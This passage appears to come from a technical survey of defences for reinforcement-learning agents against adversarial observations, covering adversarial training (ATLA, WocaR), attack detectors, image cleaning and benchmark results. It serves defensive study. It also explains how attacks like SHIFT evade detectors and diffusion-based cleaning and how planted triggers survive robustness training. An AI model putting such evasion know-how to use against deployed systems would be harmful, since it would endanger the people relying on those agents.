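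An agent can learn this kind of caution by training against an attacker. Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), from the paper that introduced SA-RL, trains the attacker against a fixed agent, then the agent against the fixed attacker, and repeats. The table shows the results for two simulated robots. SA-PPO is PPO with the same kind of penalty as SA-DQN.

| Training | Ant, normal | Ant, worst attack | HalfCheetah, normal | HalfCheetah, worst attack |
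|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5,687 | −872 | 7,117 | −660 |
| SA-PPO | 4,292 | 2,511 | 3,632 | 3,028 |
| ATLA | 4,894 | 33 | 5,417 | 2,170 |
| ATLA with memory | 5,612 | 716 | 5,766 | 2,485 |
| ATLA with memory and penalty | 5,359 | 3,765 | 6,157 | 4,806 |

ATLA on its own barely protected Ant, which has many more inputs than HalfCheetah. Combining ATLA with the penalty worked best on both robots, probably because the penalty makes the network less sensitive while training against the attacker makes it act more cautiously. Memory also helped, as the grid example suggests, but under attack on HalfCheetah, an ordinary PPO agent with memory did no better than one without it.

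These robots don't learn from images. Images are too large for ATLA's attacker, as they were for SA-RL. Sun, Zheng and colleagues therefore trained agents against PA-AD and report better robustness on several tasks. Both approaches need about twice as much interaction with the environment, because the attacker has to be trained as well.

WocaR (2022) avoids the extra play by learning a second set of Q-values, which estimate the return under the worst attack. Its target is

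r + γ · min over a′ of worst-case Q(s′, a′)

where a′ ranges only over actions that an allowed change could make the agent take. Suppose the reward is zero and the next screen offers three actions with worst-case values of 5, 1 and −4. If bounds on the network show that an attack could cause only the first two, the target is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. The agent then favours actions that do well on both sets of Q-values, so it can learn to choose the wide bridge. Nakanishi and colleagues note that WocaR works with DQN and with large inputs such as images. Like ATLA, it prepares an agent only for changes within the limit set during training.

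### Detecting and cleaning altered images

A separate program can also check each image before the agent acts. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, trained a network to predict the current Atari screen from earlier screens and actions. The policy computes action probabilities for both the predicted screen and the one it received. If the two sets of probabilities differ by more than a threshold, the program flags an attack and the agent acts on the predicted screen instead.

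Suppose the policy gives "up", "stay" and "down" probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 on the predicted screen, but 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 on the received one. The absolute differences add up to 0.7 + 0 + 0.7 = 1.4 out of a possible 2, which is strong evidence that something is wrong.

The prediction network learned from a million frames per game. The researchers tested it on DQN agents in five games, using three kinds of attack that could change each pixel by at most 0.003. The detector generally caught attacks better than three methods that examine one image at a time. The agents kept much of their normal score even when the attacker altered a large share of the images, and in Pong the detector still worked after 200 attacked frames in a row.

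In the detection tests, the attacker altered half of the images, so the results understate how much false alarms would matter in practice. Suppose a detector catches 95% of altered images and wrongly flags 2% of normal ones. Its alarms are correct 98% of the time when half the images are altered, but less than 5% of the time when only one in a thousand is. Each false alarm makes the agent act on a prediction, which may leave out an enemy that has just appeared.

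The attacker in these experiments also didn't know about the detector. Lin and colleagues leave open how well the detector would work against an attacker who did. They argue that such an attacker would have to start earlier and alter more images, which would make the attack easier to notice. But SHIFT can produce a series of false images that are consistent with one another, so a prediction based on the earlier images would match the next one.

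Cleaning means trying to repair every image instead of flagging the suspicious ones. Feature squeezing, a simple version, rounds each pixel to fewer brightness levels. With 16 levels instead of 256, rounding usually removes a change of one grey level. But if brightness is evenly spread, such a change pushes one pixel in 16 across a rounding boundary. In a DQN image, about 440 pixels would then jump by 16 grey levels, and an attacker who knows the rounding rule can choose which ones.

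A generative model can remove more of an attacker's changes. A diffusion model trained on normal play, for instance, can add noise to the received image to mask faint patterns, then remove the noise step by step to produce a likely normal screen. This works best against meaningless patterns. SHIFT's images already look like normal screens, so the model does not tend to change them back, and Sun, Liu and colleagues report that SHIFT also succeeds against defences that use diffusion models.

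### When the defence does the damage

In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) introduce a benchmark that tests combinations of agents, attacks and defences under the same rules. They tested 192 combinations over 115,200 games in two environments, a lunar lander and a motorway driving task. The agents received 8 or 25 numbers instead of images, so the results are weak evidence of how well each defence would work on pixels.

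The table gives the average return over five attack sizes from 0 to 0.05, divided by the return without an attack or a defence. Smoothing averages the last three observations. The detector replaces suspicious observations with the last one it classified as normal.

| Agent and attack | No defence | Smoothing | Feature squeezing | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lander, DQN, FGSM | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.55 | −2.02 |
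| Lander, SAC, PGD | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.35 | −0.63 |
| Motorway, DQN, FGSM | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Motorway, SAC, PGD | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.17 |

The detector harmed the lander agent far more than the attacks did, probably because it flagged normal observations and left the agent steering by old ones. Smoothing nearly halved the score of the SAC driving agent, which the attacks hadn't affected, even though Mohan and colleagues describe the method as consistently strong. Averaging observations makes them out of date, which can do more harm than a small error.

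The PPO lander seemed to benefit from attacks, scoring as much as 1.47 under one of them. It had barely learned to land, so a small disturbance could improve its score by accident. Robustness results mean little unless the agent is already good at the task.

The benchmark doesn't yet include learned attacks. Its attacks also use the policy's derivatives without accounting for the defence, so even the modest gains from smoothing might shrink against an attacker that does account for it.

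### The cost in normal score

Robust training often lowers an agent's normal score, by an amount that depends on the method. Li and colleagues compared ordinary training with training against the strongest attacker they could find during learning. The last column shows the lowest score under six kinds of disturbance.

| Robot | Normal score, ordinary training | Normal score, robust training | Change | Worst attack, robust training |
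|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,101 | −32% | 1,001 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 2,095 | −56% | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 1,412 | −72% | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | 1,709 | −68% | 1,648 |

In theory, the two kinds of training should lead to the same best policy if the attacker can't change which action is best. Li and colleagues think the problem is the search for that policy. Training improves a policy through many small changes, and a strong attacker makes most of those changes look worse, so the search gets stuck on a cautious policy that earns little. Their method, BARPO, varies the attacker's strength to avoid this. They report that it scores higher than plain robust training, both with and without an attack.

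Other results suggest that a large loss in normal score isn't inevitable. ATLA with memory and a penalty lowered Ant's normal score by only 6%. SA-DQN with bounds left the score unchanged in Pong and lowered it by 6% in Bank Heist and 12% in Freeway. On Humanoid, a simulated robot with 376 inputs, the penalty raised the normal score from 5,271 to 6,624. These agents faced different attacks, so the percentages don't rank the methods, but they show that a developer should measure the loss for each method and task.

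### Threats outside the limit

SA-DQN, RADIAL, ATLA and WocaR all defend against changes to the observation within a set limit, but many attacks aren't confined to such a limit. A false ball in Pong changes a few pixels by up to 255 grey levels, so a certificate that covers changes of one grey level doesn't apply to it. Nor does it apply to a sticker in front of a camera, or to the harmless-looking three-pixel shift in Space Invaders, which changes the pixels at the edges of the shields by far more than one level.

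Defences that make an agent less sensitive to faint changes don't remove its learned response to a planted trigger, such as a clearly visible square. Protection against triggers has to start with the training data, the rewards and the source of any downloaded network, all of which these defences assume are trustworthy. The defences also can't help if an intruder replaces the agent's action after the network has calculated it.

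A hostile opponent doesn't alter the images the agent receives, so there is no tampering for a detector to find or a generative model to remove. Training against a wider range of opponents is a more direct remedy, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will withstand an opponent it has never met.
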